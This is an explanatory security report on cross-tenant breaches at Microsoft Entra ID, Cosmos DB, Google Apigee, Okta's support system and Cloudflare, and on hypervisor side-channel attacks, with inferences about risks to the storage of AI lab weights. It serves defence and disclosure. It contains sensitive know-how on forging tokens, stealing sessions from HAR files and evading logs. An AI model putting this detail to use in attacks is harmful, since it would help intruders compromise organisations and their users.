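The flaw was in Azure AD Graph, an older interface that programs use to read and change an organisation's Entra ID directory. On 12 July, Mollema found that it accepted Actor tokens, so an intruder who had taken over a company's own mail server could have become an administrator of that company's cloud tenant. He decided this was serious enough to report to Microsoft.

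While writing the report on 14 July, he changed the tenant named in the outer token to another of his test tenants. He expected the interface to reject the token, but it returned an error that the user did not exist in that tenant, which meant that it had accepted the token and looked for the user. When he named a user who did exist there, it returned that tenant's data.

The signed Actor token came from tenant A, but the unsigned token around it named tenant B. The interface verified the signature and then granted access to tenant B. It should have compared the two tenants and rejected the request.

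An attacker also needed the internal number of a user in the target tenant. Entra ID assigned these numbers in sequence, and Mollema estimated that guessing a valid one would take minutes to hours. The tenant's identifier was public. Neither was designed as a password, so the tenant check was the only real barrier between one customer and another.

### What an intruder could have reached

An intruder posing as an ordinary user could have read most of the target's directory, including staff details, groups, security policies, application permissions and stored recovery keys for encrypted disks. An intruder posing as a Global Administrator, the highest role in a tenant, could also have changed all of this. They could have created a new administrator account and logged in normally to Microsoft 365 or any other service that relied on Entra ID. Global Administrators can also give themselves rights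 over the organisation's Azure subscriptions, which contain its rented servers and storage.

The damage could have spread quickly. Organisations often invite people from other companies into their tenants as guests, and a guest's record contained the number that identified that person in their home tenant. From each tenant, an intruder could therefore have used these numbers to enter several more. Mollema tested the individual steps only in his own tenants, but he estimated that an intruder could have collected enough information to compromise most of the world's tenants within minutes. Microsoft's own tenant would probably have been among the first, because its consultants are guests of so many customers.

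Mollema does not discuss AI labs, but the consequences for a lab are fairly clear. If it relied on Entra ID and Azure as OpenAI did in 2024, an intruder posing as a Global Administrator could have taken control of the Azure subscription and changed who could read the weights. Keeping the weights at Amazon or Google would not necessarily have helped if staff logged in there through Entra ID, because the intruder could have taken over an engineer's account. Weights that the lab had encrypted itself would have stayed unreadable if access to the decryption key did not also depend on Entra ID.

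Even an intruder who only read the directory could have learned, for example, who approves access to the weights and which devices those people use. That would help the intruder choose whom to deceive or bribe.

### Settings that did not apply and logs that did not exist

Entra ID customers can set rules, known as Conditional Access, that require an approved device or a physical login key. Entra ID did not apply these rules to Actor tokens. The impersonation token also bypassed login, because the attacker could write it on a private computer without contacting Entra ID. Mollema concluded that no setting could have protected a tenant. Michael Bargury, the technology chief of the security firm Zenity, likewise said Microsoft's existing controls had no effect, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft patches critical Entra ID flaws that endangered millions of tenants*.

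The victim's logs would have recorded very little, as the following table, based on Mollema's account, shows.

| Intruder's action | Trace in the victim's tenant |
|---|---|
| Obtain an Actor token | None; even if Microsoft had logged the request, the entry would have been in the intruder's tenant |
| Write the impersonation token | None; this happened on the intruder's own computer |
| Read the directory | None; Azure AD Graph did not log individual requests, apart from a very limited trial of such logging |
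| Change the directory | Usually an audit entry under the name of a real administrator |

The audit entries for changes combined the impersonated administrator's login name with the display name of a Microsoft service, such as Exchange. Mollema developed a search for this mismatch with two other researchers and published it. Before then, a defender who saw such an entry would probably have mistaken it for an administrator's normal work.

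The search also leaves out group operations, because Microsoft's products legitimately used Actor tokens for some group changes and the researchers wanted to avoid false alarms. Many organisations control access by adding people to groups. A lab that controlled access to its weights this way would have had to check separately whether an intruder had added an account to the right group. It would also have needed logs from before the fix, two months earlier.

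### The fix and the severity score

Microsoft opened a case on 14 July, the day of the report, and asked Mollema the next day to stop testing. It released a worldwide fix on 17 July and confirmed on 23 July that it had resolved the problem. Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's Security Response Center told The Stack that engineers had changed the code that validated the tokens. On 6 August, Microsoft also stopped customers from using credentials like the one on Mollema's test system to obtain Actor tokens for Azure AD Graph.

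The public learned of the flaw much later, when Microsoft published its notice on 4 September and Mollema published his account on 17 September. SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise* contrasted the seriousness of the flaw with Microsoft's brief notice, which told customers that they did not need to do anything. Customers had nothing to repair, since the faulty code ran only on Microsoft's machines, but the repair would not have removed an administrator account that an intruder had already created. Practical 365 advised customers to search their logs anyway.

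The flaw has the highest possible severity score, 10.0, in *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), MITRE's entry for it in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws. The Stack initially reported a score of 9. According to Practical 365, Microsoft argued for a score between 8.7 and 9.0 because finding a user's number took "measurable effort", but much of the security community disagreed. The entry, last updated in February 2026, still gives 10.0 and rates the attack's complexity as low. CISA added that an attacker could automate the attack.

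Microsoft has since restricted Actor tokens further. According to later slides by Mollema, Exchange Online and SharePoint Online no longer accept them, and Microsoft's internal use of them also seemed to have declined.

### What the finding of no abuse can establish

"We found no evidence of abuse of this vulnerability," Gallagher told The Stack. Practical 365 asked how Microsoft could know, given that nobody logged the use of the tokens. It quoted Roei Sherman of the security firm Mitiga, who said defenders still could not be sure whether anyone had used the flaw. SecurityWeek wrote that Mollema had found no evidence either, but in his own account he only reports the result of Microsoft's internal search. That search seems to have been the only investigation.

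Microsoft may have had better records than its customers. Mollema tested the service from outside, so he could see which logs a customer received but not everything Microsoft recorded about its own machines. Gallagher did not specify which records Microsoft had searched or how far back they went. Microsoft also has not said when the flaw first appeared, so its records may not cover the whole time an intruder could have used it.

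The search was also harder than the one for Storm-0558's forged tokens, which were identifiable because they were signed with a disused key. Actor tokens carried a valid signature from a key in normal use. To recognise an attack that only read data, Microsoft would have needed a record of both the tenant that obtained the token and the tenant whose data the attacker read.

How reassuring the result is depends on how likely the search was to find real abuse. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab had put the probability of past abuse at 10 per cent. If the search would have caught nine cases in ten, finding nothing reduces that probability to about 1 per cent. If it would have caught only one in ten, the probability falls only to about 9 per cent. Microsoft has not published enough detail for outsiders to estimate what share of cases its search would have caught. Its statement is probably stronger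 evidence that no intruder changed anything than that none quietly read a directory, because changes would usually have left the unusual audit entries.

### Impersonation without a stolen key

The flaw resembles the missing issuer check that Storm-0558 exploited, but Mollema needed only a tenant of his own, without the stolen key that Storm-0558 required. He told The Stack that obtaining the token in a trial tenant would be trivial for an attacker who understood the process.

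An attacker's main obstacle was therefore a lack of knowledge. Microsoft had not documented Actor tokens, and Mollema had studied Azure AD Graph closely for years. This obstacle might have stopped a casual criminal, but a state with good researchers could have made the same discovery and kept it secret.

Several of the defences that Microsoft and its competitors adopted against key theft would not have helped against this flaw. A hardware security module would have made no difference, because Microsoft's own service used the key as intended. Replacing keys more often would also have failed, because an attacker could have requested a new token. A database of issued tokens, like Google's, would have listed the Actor token as genuine.

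Separate keys for each tenant, as Oracle described, could have stopped the attack if the receiving service had verified each signature with the key of the tenant being accessed. A signature made with tenant A's key would then have failed for tenant B. With a shared key, the separation depended on every receiving service checking that the tenants matched. Gallagher said Microsoft wanted all its applications to use standard software kits, which should reduce the number of places where a developer can forget that check.

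### Later flaws at Microsoft and Google

Researchers have continued to find serious flaws in Entra ID. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42901* (2026) lists one from May 2026 with a score of 10.0, caused by a failure to check the origin of a request. A Microsoft notice (2026) from August describes another with the same score, which could have let an outsider run code on the service without logging in. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Entra ID Flaw that Could Allow Remote Code Execution* mentions early reports that intruders had exploited it, but Microsoft corrected its notice a day after publication to say that nobody had. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-83941* (2026) lists a third flaw, from September, which had a score of 9.9 and involved a missing authorisation check. Microsoft fixed all three, but the notices describe each flaw in a single sentence, which is too little for a customer to judge whether its own tenant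 was exposed.

Much more is public about a flaw in Azure Cosmos DB, a database service that Microsoft rents to customers and also uses for its own products. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* explains how the company's researchers, with help from an AI system, started from their own database and obtained a key that gave access to everyone else's. Cosmos DB converted some customers' queries into program code and ran it in a restricted environment. The researchers escaped from that environment and reached a gateway, a program that handled queries for many customers. The gateway could use a signing key to retrieve the access key of any Cosmos DB account, in any region.

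The same signing key gave access to directories of accounts that an attacker could have searched for a particular organisation. Closing a database off from the internet would not have protected it, because the gateway enforced that restriction. OpenAI's private link to its weight storage is part of a different service, but it also relies on the provider's software to keep other traffic out. A lab would be more likely to use Cosmos DB for user records or conversation histories than for model weights. Wiz said that Entra ID, Teams and Copilot also store data there, and that an attacker could potentially have reached that data.

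Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft blocked the route to the gateway within 48 hours. Removing the platform-wide key took until July 2026 because Microsoft had to redesign part of the service. During those eight months, another route to the gateway might have exposed the key again, though Microsoft says extensive testing found no similar route. Microsoft also reviewed its access logs and found no unauthorised activity beyond the researchers' tests. The Hacker News' *Azure Cosmos DB Flaw Exposed Platform-Wide Key That Could Access Any Database* (2026) pointed out that Microsoft had not disclosed what period the review covered or how long the flaw had existed. The flaw has no CVE number or severity score, so it is easy to miss when listing Microsoft's worst flaws.

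Google had a comparable problem in Apigee, a service that companies place between their applications and the people who use them. Google gives each Apigee customer a separate project, but Amiad, in *GatewayToHeaven*, found that a service account inside his own project could also read storage that held other customers' records. Some of those records contained users' access tokens in readable form. Anyone who copied a token that was still valid could have used the customer's application as that user. GCVE's *CVE-2025-13292* (2025), another catalogue entry, confirms that an attacker could have read and altered other customers' data. Amiad did not try to alter any because he feared damaging live systems.

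Focal Security notes that the flaw did not affect Apigee Hybrid, a version that customers run on infrastructure they manage, because it does not use the shared storage. Customers therefore had an alternative, but those who choose Hybrid must secure that infrastructure themselves. Focal Security still recommends Google's fully managed version for smaller organisations with less technical skill.

Apigee had a second flaw of this kind in 2026. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy* describes how an attacker could make one of Google's service accounts fetch data from another customer's storage. The storage accepted the account's requests because the account had legitimate access to both customers. Google fixed the flaw on 12 June 2026, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-12879 Detail*.

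Tenable also found a flaw in Vertex AI Workbench, a Google product for developing AI models. An attacker in another tenant could have stolen a developer's access token, but only after persuading the developer to click a button (Tenable, 2026). Training staff to recognise such tricks might have prevented this theft, but it would not have stopped attacks using the flaws in Entra ID, Cosmos DB and Apigee, which required no mistake by the victim.

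## The breaches of Okta's support system

Intruders entered the customer support operation of Okta, a specialist identity provider, in January 2022 and again in autumn 2023. They used the access that support workers need for their jobs, first through a contractor's computer and later through an account that could open customers' files. Okta reported no flaw in its login service in either case.

### The contractor's computer in January 2022

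Okta hired some of its support engineers through Sykes, an outsourcing company that Sitel had bought in September 2021. On 20 January 2022, Okta's security staff received an alert that someone in a new location had added a password to the Okta account of one of these engineers. The engineer did not approve the second login step, so the intruder could not get in. Okta suspended the account 70 minutes after the alert and told Sitel, which hired a forensic firm.

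Okta believed it had stopped the attack, but on 22 March a criminal group called Lapsus$ published screenshots from the engineer's computer. Okta (2022) explained that the intruder had taken remote control of a machine that was already logged in, and compared this to a stranger sitting down at a computer left unattended in a coffee shop. The forensic firm had finished its report on 10 March. Okta received a summary without the screenshots a week later, and the full report only on 22 March.

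The engineer worked mainly in an internal tool called SuperUser. Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022) says that support engineers could see lists of a customer's users and trigger resets of their passwords and second login steps, but could not create or delete users, download customer databases or choose a new password. Okta argued that an attacker would also need the user's email account to benefit from a reset. Lapsus$ replied that resets would be enough to compromise many customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Okta Confirms 2.5% of Customers Impacted by Lapsus Breach*. The danger probably varied among customers, because it depends on how well each one protects the mailbox or help desk that completes a reset.

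Okta first said the breach might have affected up to 366 customers, about 2.5 per cent of the total. It had examined more than 125,000 log entries and counted every customer whose tenant any Sitel worker had opened between 16 and 21 January, when the intruder had access to Sitel's systems. The count included customers whose tenants Sitel workers had opened for ordinary support, so the true number was probably lower.

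In April, Okta (2022) reduced the number of affected customers to two, based on a report by a forensic firm it had hired. The intruder had controlled one workstation for 25 minutes on 21 January, opened two customers' tenants in SuperUser and seen some information in Okta's chat and task-tracking systems. The firm found that the intruder had not managed to change any settings, reset any logins or impersonate any customer.

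Okta admitted that it should have demanded more information from Sitel, and that it would have decided differently in January about telling customers if it had known all the facts. It ended its contract with Sitel, took over managing the contractors' devices that could access its support tools, and restricted what those tools displayed. These measures addressed the weaknesses of an outside contractor, but the next breach came through a laptop that Okta already managed.

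### What a browser recording holds

Support staff often cannot reproduce a customer's problem, because it may depend on that customer's settings or account. They therefore ask for a HAR (HTTP Archive) file, which records the traffic between a browser and a website. The customer turns on recording in the browser, repeats the steps that cause the problem and uploads the file. The file lists each request the browser sent and each response it received, with their addresses, times and technical details, so that a technician can find the request that failed.

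The recording usually includes the session cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends with each request to keep the user logged in. The cookie is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it from the file can continue the user's session without a password or physical login key.

Okta's first public notice about the 2023 breach, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury), advised customers to remove cookies and tokens from a HAR file before sharing it. Okta's instructions already contained such a warning, but *Five Lessons Learned From Okta's Support Site Breach* (Sanabria, 2024) observed that customers did not seem to follow it widely and Okta did not seem to enforce it. An administrator dealing with a fault may also hesitate to edit the file for fear of deleting details the technician needs.

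### From a saved password to five hijacked sessions

The 2023 breach began with the password of a service account that could view and update customers' cases in Okta's support system. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), by Okta's security chief, reports that the password probably leaked through an employee's personal Google account. The employee had signed in to that account in the Chrome browser on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password had been saved to it.

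Chrome can sync such passwords to a person's other devices, which an employer does not control. Bradbury thought the intruder had most likely broken into the employee's Google account or a personal device, but he did not establish which. He does not mention a second login step on the service account. Such accounts often lack one because no particular person is there to approve a login.

The intruder had access from 28 September to 17 October and opened files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1 per cent of Okta's total. Some were HAR files containing session tokens that still worked, and the intruder used those tokens to take over sessions at five customers.

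Okta ran its support system separately from its login service, which the intruder did not break into. The separation did little to protect these five customers, because the files contained tokens that the login service accepted.

### Why Okta missed the downloads

The password company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September, a day after the intruder first gained access. BeyondTrust, which sells tools for controlling administrators' accounts, did so on 2 October, and a third customer on 12 October. Okta began investigating after the first report but suspected that someone at 1Password had fallen victim to malware or a fake login page.

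Okta's investigators did not notice the intruder's downloads for 14 days because they checked the log entries connected with support cases. When someone opened a file from its support case, the system recorded an event linked to that file. The intruder instead used the system's Files tab, which produced a different type of event with a different record number.

The same gap misled 1Password. Okta's logs recorded its support engineer opening 1Password's HAR file only after the attack. 1Password's staff tested the logs by downloading the file from the support case, and the download appeared in them. 1Password's *Security Incident report* (2023) therefore ruled out earlier access by the support engineer. The test was sensible, but it used the normal route to the file, so it could not reveal that another route left a different log entry. 1Password's leading theory was then that malware had infected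 its employee's laptop, although a scan had found none.

BeyondTrust concluded sooner that Okta's support system was compromised. Its administrator used a physical login key, so investigators could quickly rule out a fake login page. They found no sign of an intruder on the administrator's devices, but noticed that the attack came within 30 minutes of a HAR file being uploaded, and the company's staff rarely created such files. On 3 October, BeyondTrust asked Okta's support staff to pass the matter to their security team, and it repeated its warning in calls on 11 and 13 October (BeyondTrust, 2023).

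Charlotte Wylie, Okta's deputy security chief, told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that Okta initially did not think a breach of its own systems had caused the activity in BeyondTrust's alert. On 13 October, BeyondTrust gave Okta a network address that the intruder had used. Okta searched its logs for the address and, on 16 October, found the service account used for the downloads. It disabled the account the next day.

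On 17 October, Okta cancelled the tokens in the files it knew the intruder had downloaded, but a delay in the support system's logs had hidden the intruder's last few hours of activity. Okta found further downloads and cancelled the tokens in those files on 19 October. This probably explains how the intruder could attack Cloudflare on 18 October, after Okta had closed the service account. Cloudflare concluded that the intruder had still been inside the support system that day, but a token stolen earlier would also explain the attack.

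Most Storm-0558 victims lacked the logs they needed, whereas Okta had recorded most of the evidence from the beginning but did not search for it correctly. If a provider assures a lab that nobody opened its files, the lab should therefore ask which types of event the provider checked.

### The list of support users

On 29 November, Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) disclosed that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system. This affected all customers of Okta's two main product lines except those in two high-security government environments, which had a separate support system. A few weeks earlier, Okta had said that the incident affected only 134 customers. Most of the customers now known to be affected had lost only contact details.

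The intruder had run the report at 15:06 UTC on 28 September, the first day of access. Okta's investigators had recreated it but left its filters on, so they got a much shorter list. When they reviewed their work in November, they noticed that the file recorded in the log was larger than theirs. After they removed the filters, the two sizes were much closer.

For 99.6 per cent of the people on the list, the only contact information was a name and email address. The report also had fields for telephone numbers and the date of the last password change, but most fields were blank, according to TechTarget's *Okta*. The list was still useful to criminals because many of the people on it were Okta administrators. Okta said 94 per cent of its customers already required administrators to use a second login step, so about 6 per cent did not.

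Before the theft, between 29 July and 19 August 2023, callers persuaded help desks at several companies to reset the second login steps of powerful Okta accounts. They compromised four Okta customers, including the casino company Caesars Entertainment, according to TechTarget's *1Password stops attack linked to Okta breach* (2023). Okta said it had no direct evidence that anyone was using the stolen list of names this way.

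The security firm Stroz Friedberg later reviewed the breach for Okta. Okta said the firm found no evidence of malicious activity beyond what Okta had already disclosed. Okta offered the forensic report to customers and partners.

### What 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare saw

Three of the five customers whose sessions the intruder hijacked published their own accounts of the breach. Cloudflare's first account is *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023).

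| Customer | What the intruder did | What revealed the attack | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password, 29 September | Changed and activated a login route through Google; requested a list of administrators | An automatic email to the employee whose session the intruder was using | A quick response and removal of the login route |
| BeyondTrust, 2 October | Tried the administrators' website, then created a disguised account | Alerts about unusual administrator activity | A rule allowing only managed devices; quick removal of the new account |
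| Cloudflare, 18 October | Used an administrator's session and compromised two employee accounts | Internal monitoring, which the company describes only briefly | Early detection and separate protection of production systems |

The intruder's most dangerous step at 1Password was to change and activate a connection between Okta and the company's Google environment. Such connections let Okta accept logins that another identity provider has confirmed. The intruder tried to log in through the altered connection on 2 October, but by then 1Password had removed it and blocked logins from outside identity providers. When 1Password wrote its report, it could not tell whether the intruder had the Google login details needed to complete the attack. Canahuati (2023) later confirmed in *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* that the company's Google environment was not affected.

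1Password discovered the intrusion early because an employee read an email about a list of administrators and realised they had not requested it. The intruder had also viewed groups and taken other less sensitive actions that left no entries in the logs available to 1Password. If the intruder had not requested the list, the company might have discovered the altered login route much later. After the incident, it shortened administrators' sessions, reduced the number of its most powerful accounts and added alerts.

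At BeyondTrust, the stolen cookie came from an administrator who had logged in with a physical key, but the intruder could still use it. The intruder was blocked from the administrators' website because BeyondTrust allowed access only from managed devices with Okta's login app. Okta had not set this rule by default.

The rule about managed devices delayed the intruder, but it did not apply to Okta's programming interface (API), which accepted the same cookie and offered the same administrative functions. The intruder switched to the API and created an account named "svc_network_backup", which looked like one of BeyondTrust's ordinary service accounts. BeyondTrust disabled the account before the intruder could use it.

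Cloudflare discovered the attack more than 24 hours before Okta notified it. The company said it had contained the attack before the intruder could reach customer data or its production network. It credited several of its own security products, and BeyondTrust also credited a product it sells. Their timelines are detailed and broadly agree with Okta's, but their praise for these tools is also advertising.

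All three companies sell security products, as Sanabria pointed out, and they probably watch their administrators' accounts more closely than most Okta customers do. The other two customers had not published reports by early November 2023. The three reports are therefore weak evidence of what would happen to an average company, although a frontier lab should be able to match these companies' monitoring.

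### Cloudflare's second intrusion

*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes how someone used credentials stolen in the October attack to return to Cloudflare's systems in November. Cloudflare had meant to replace thousands of leaked credentials but missed one access token and three service accounts, because its staff wrongly believed they were unused.

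The token and the three service accounts each served an ordinary connection between two pieces of business software. The token let Moveworks, an outside product, reach Cloudflare's internal documentation and software development tools, made by Atlassian. One service account gave another product, Smartsheet, administrator rights over the database for tracking tasks and bugs. The second could reach the source code, and the third gave access to an Amazon cloud environment that held no customer data.

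The intruder began testing the credentials on 14 November and entered the internal wiki and the task database the next day. The intruder searched for words such as "secret", "token" and "remote access", which led to 202 of the wiki's 194,100 pages and 36 of more than two million tasks. The intruder read about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach, replacing secrets and bypassing the second login step. On 16 November, the intruder created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep access if Cloudflare disabled the service account.

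On 22 November, the intruder installed Sliver, a program for controlling a computer remotely, on the Atlassian server. Over the next day the intruder viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them to that server. Cloudflare could not confirm that the copies had left its network but assumed they had. Almost all the copied repositories concerned backups, global network management, identity, remote access or the tools that set up Cloudflare's servers.

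These are tiny shares of Cloudflare's records, but the intruder chose the material most useful for a further attack. The intruder also tried and failed to reach a server in a new data centre in São Paulo.

An automatic alert exposed the intrusion on 23 November, eight days after the intruder entered the Atlassian systems. The intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrators' group at 15:58, and the alert came two minutes later. Staff disabled that account at 16:35 and the false employee account at 17:23. Cloudflare removed Sliver on 24 November. The security firm CrowdStrike, which investigated independently, dated the intruder's last activity to that morning.

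Cloudflare then spent more than a month making sure the intruder could not return. It replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. It also sent the equipment from São Paulo back to the manufacturers. They found nothing wrong, but Cloudflare replaced the equipment anyway.

Prince and colleagues suspected that a state was behind the attack and believed the intruder wanted lasting access to Cloudflare's global network. They saw no evidence that the intruder had reached that network, customer databases or the company's AI models. Physical login keys and barriers between systems had stopped several attempts to go further. Cloudflare had detected the October attack within a day and knew which provider it had come through, but the four forgotten credentials still gave the intruder access for more than a week.

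### Okta's remedies

Okta disabled the stolen service account, blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on its work laptops and added monitoring to the support system. It later announced changes to how customers' administrators got access to that system and how long it kept their data. Deleting files sooner would leave less for a future intruder to find, but it would not have helped BeyondTrust, whose file was less than half an hour old.

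Okta also added an optional feature to its login product that made administrators log in again if their session moved to a different network. The intruder at BeyondTrust connected from Malaysia and the one at 1Password from a rented server in the United States, so the check would probably have interrupted both. Because it compared only the networks' operators, a thief using the same internet company as the victim could avoid it. Binding the session to the device would be stricter.

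New limits on administrators' sessions ended them after 12 hours, or after 15 minutes without activity. A thief who acts within half an hour can beat the longer limit and may be able to keep a session active. Okta's other additions do more against this kind of attack:

- Customers can require a fresh login step before an administrator takes a high-impact action.
- Administrators can request powerful roles for a limited time instead of holding them permanently. A stolen session would then often carry fewer rights.
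- Customers can block requests from anonymising services, which hide the sender's location. Most of the addresses Okta published after the breach belonged to commercial services of this kind.
- Customers can restrict the programming interface to approved networks when programs use a particular type of Okta token. Okta does not say whether this also covers the session cookies that BeyondTrust's intruder used.

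Many of these protections worked only if customers turned them on. In early 2024, Cybersecurity Dive quoted a critic, Maude, who welcomed the improvements but warned that Okta had not enabled them by default. BeyondTrust's experience supports the criticism, since a rule BeyondTrust had added itself stopped the intruder at the administrators' website.

The HAR files still needed cleaning. *Okta compromise (and HAR sanitizer for all) special edition* (Tomé and Zaman, 2023) presented a free tool that Cloudflare released for removing sensitive data from them. Sanabria thought providers should also clean the files on arrival, because some customers will always ignore the warning. Who must clean the files is a question of shared responsibility, but a provider that cleans every file does not depend on thousands of administrators remembering to.

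### Attacks on Okta's customers in 2026

Published accounts of several 2026 incidents involving Okta's name do not describe another confirmed break-in at Okta itself. In January, a criminal group was trying to steal Okta logins at about 100 large companies. Its members phoned employees and guided them through a fake login page, which captured passwords and codes as the employees typed them. TechRadar's *Massive identity theft campaign targeting Okta single sign-on* reported no confirmed victims. The researchers who found the campaign called a hijacked Okta session a "skeleton key" to every application in a company.

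Another group used similar telephone calls from March onwards. Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters-linked crew resurfaces on new leak site* (2026) reports that a new website, Inception, appeared on 16 November and listed organisations that the group had prepared to attack. Within five days the site named seven companies as victims, including the chip designer AMD, but nobody had verified the claims. Most of the group's fake login pages imitated a customer's Okta page. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Inception Extortion Brand Tied to SSO Vishing Campaign* (2026), Okta said the method could not defeat physical login keys and similar protections.

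In October, activists published data on more than 40,000 employees of the US Department of Homeland Security, including some who worked undercover. The data supposedly came from Okta, but Reuters could not confirm this, and Okta said it had no evidence that anyone had compromised its data or systems (The Korea Times, *Leak website releases data on thousands of US Homeland Security employees*, 2026). The activists said they had used compromised user credentials (Kelly, *A severe operational failure that places the physical safety of undercover personnel*, 2026). If so, the weak point was a user's account, not Okta's support system. Job titles and email groups were enough to identify people in secret roles, which illustrates how much an identity provider's directory can reveal about an organisation.

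### What a similar breach could give an attacker against a lab

None of the published accounts names a frontier lab as a victim of the Okta breaches, so the consequences for a lab can only be inferred. If a lab's login administrator uploaded a HAR file to the identity provider, an intruder in the support system could copy the session cookie from it. The intruder could then try the same steps as at 1Password and BeyondTrust, adding an account that looks routine or a new way to log in. Either would keep working after the stolen session ended.

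The route from there to the model weights would depend on how the lab controls its storage. If group membership alone gives access to the files, the new account would be enough. A lab that requires several people to approve access, as OpenAI did in 2024, would be harder to steal from. But if all the approvers log in through the same identity provider, an intruder with full administrator's rights might be able to impersonate each of them, and the approvals would appear to come from several people. A separate login key that the approval system checks without relying on the identity provider would prevent this.

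Copying terabytes of weights would take time and might trigger other alarms. Source code and internal documents are much smaller, and staff usually reach them through the same login. Cloudflare worried mainly about passwords and flaws in its stolen code, since it publishes much of its code anyway. A lab's training code could itself be valuable to a competitor, who may learn from it how to build a similar model. An intruder might also learn from the lab's wiki where the lab keeps checkpoints, who can approve access and which outside programs connect to its systems.

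The list of support users would be less valuable to an attacker. It would probably name the few people at the lab who administer its logins, and the attacker could then call one of them, posing as the identity provider's support staff, and ask for a new recording. An administrator who had just reported a real fault might find the request ordinary.

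## Experiments that broke isolation between cloud customers

The intruders in the Microsoft and Okta cases used stolen or forged logins. An attacker can also rent a virtual machine on the same physical computer as the victim's and try to get past the hypervisor that separates the two. Most public knowledge of this method comes from researchers who attacked their own virtual machines.

### How a hypervisor keeps virtual machines apart

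Programs use memory addresses that the operating system translates into physical locations. In a virtual machine, the processor translates those locations again, using a table that only the hypervisor can change. Two virtual machines can therefore use the same address and reach different memory, and neither can reach a location missing from its table. When a virtual machine needs a disk or a network connection, the processor usually switches to the hypervisor, which handles the request and then resumes the virtual machine.

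A mistake in the hypervisor's code can let a program escape from its virtual machine and take over the host, the physical computer underneath. One hypervisor serves every virtual machine on the host, so a single escape can expose them all. One such mistake is to accept more data from a virtual machine than the hypervisor has reserved space for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses that data carefully can make the host run the attacker's instructions. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security research, cites overflows of this kind in QEMU, a widely used program that imitates a virtual machine's hardware, such as its graphics and network cards.

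Even when the hypervisor's code is correct, data can also leak through a side channel, an indirect clue such as the time an operation takes. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a program that compares a guess with a secret one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. A guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to fail, so someone who times many guesses can work out the secret character by character.

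Processors have similar side effects. Each core, the part that runs instructions, keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. A program can tell whether data was already in the cache by timing how long it takes to read. To save time, the core predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it loaded stays in the cache. Spectre and Meltdown, made public in 2018, are flaws of this type.

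### L1TF Reloaded

In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues at universities in Amsterdam and Birmingham combined two old weaknesses into an attack called L1TF Reloaded and tried it on the commercial clouds of Google and Amazon. They were testing whether the 2018 flaws were relatively harmless, as many people believed by 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025).

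L1TF (L1 Terminal Fault) affects older Intel processors. When a virtual machine uses an entry it has marked invalid in its own address table, the processor should stop, but it briefly treats the address in that entry as a location in the host's physical memory, without checking the hypervisor's table. If the core's cache holds a copy of the data at that location, the virtual machine can infer that data.

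Providers had responded by emptying the cache before a virtual machine resumes and by never letting two customers use one core at the same time. But a core can run two streams of instructions at once, so the hypervisor could still be working in one while a customer's virtual machine ran in the other. The Linux documentation called the practical danger of this gap debatable. Most of what the hypervisor normally handles, such as records about the attacker's own virtual machine, is not worth stealing.

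Hertogh's team found a way to make the hypervisor fetch the secrets. Hypervisor code often checks that a number supplied by a virtual machine is within a list's bounds before looking up that entry. An attacker can train the processor to predict that the check will succeed, so it loads data from far outside the list before detecting the error. Developers had considered this harmless unless a further instruction let the attacker measure the data. L1TF removed the need for that instruction, because the attacker's other stream could read the data directly from the shared cache.

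The team found suitable code within a few hours by reading KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, which Google and Amazon use as the basis for their own hypervisors. In 2020, Google had tried to remove all the code of this kind that it could find in KVM.

The attacker also had to find one key in roughly 800 gigabytes of memory. An operating system's records contain the addresses of other records, so the attacker followed these addresses from their own virtual machine to the host's list of running programs. From there, the addresses led to the victim's virtual machine and then to the private key of a web server. Anyone with that key can impersonate the website.

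The researchers rented whole machines as ordinary customers, with both companies' permission, and put only their own virtual machines on them. On Google's N1 machines, they obtained the complete key in 25 of 28 runs, taking 14.2 hours on average. Finding the starting point took 10.9 of those hours and varied from half an hour to three days, while copying the key took less than half an hour. When the team added virtual machines that kept the memory, disks and network busy, all ten further runs succeeded and the average time rose only to 15.2 hours.

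Neither company's monitoring detected anything during several months of work, although Google had run systems since 2018 to catch some attacks of this kind. A provider's statement that it has seen no such attack is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

The researchers placed both virtual machines on the same host themselves, so the experiment did not test how an attacker would get onto the victim's host. *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who rents virtual machines and then finds out which other customers are on the same hosts. That would suit an attacker who would accept any customer's data. Someone who wanted a particular lab's secrets would have to keep renting machines until one shared a host with the lab's, and nobody measured how long that would take.

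The attack also requires an old processor. Hertogh and colleagues estimated that 4 of Amazon's 10 Intel-based general-purpose machine types, and 4 of Google's 20, might use a vulnerable one. A lab's AI servers are likely to be newer, so they are probably less exposed than its supporting systems, such as those that build software or handle logins.

### Why Amazon's design resisted

On Amazon's C5 machines, the same attack read some of the hypervisor's data and revealed that two other virtual machines existed, but it could not read anything inside them. Ordinary Linux gives the hypervisor an address for all the memory in the machine, so a wrong guess by the processor can load any of it. Amazon removes customers' memory from the hypervisor's address table, so the processor has no address from which to load their data.

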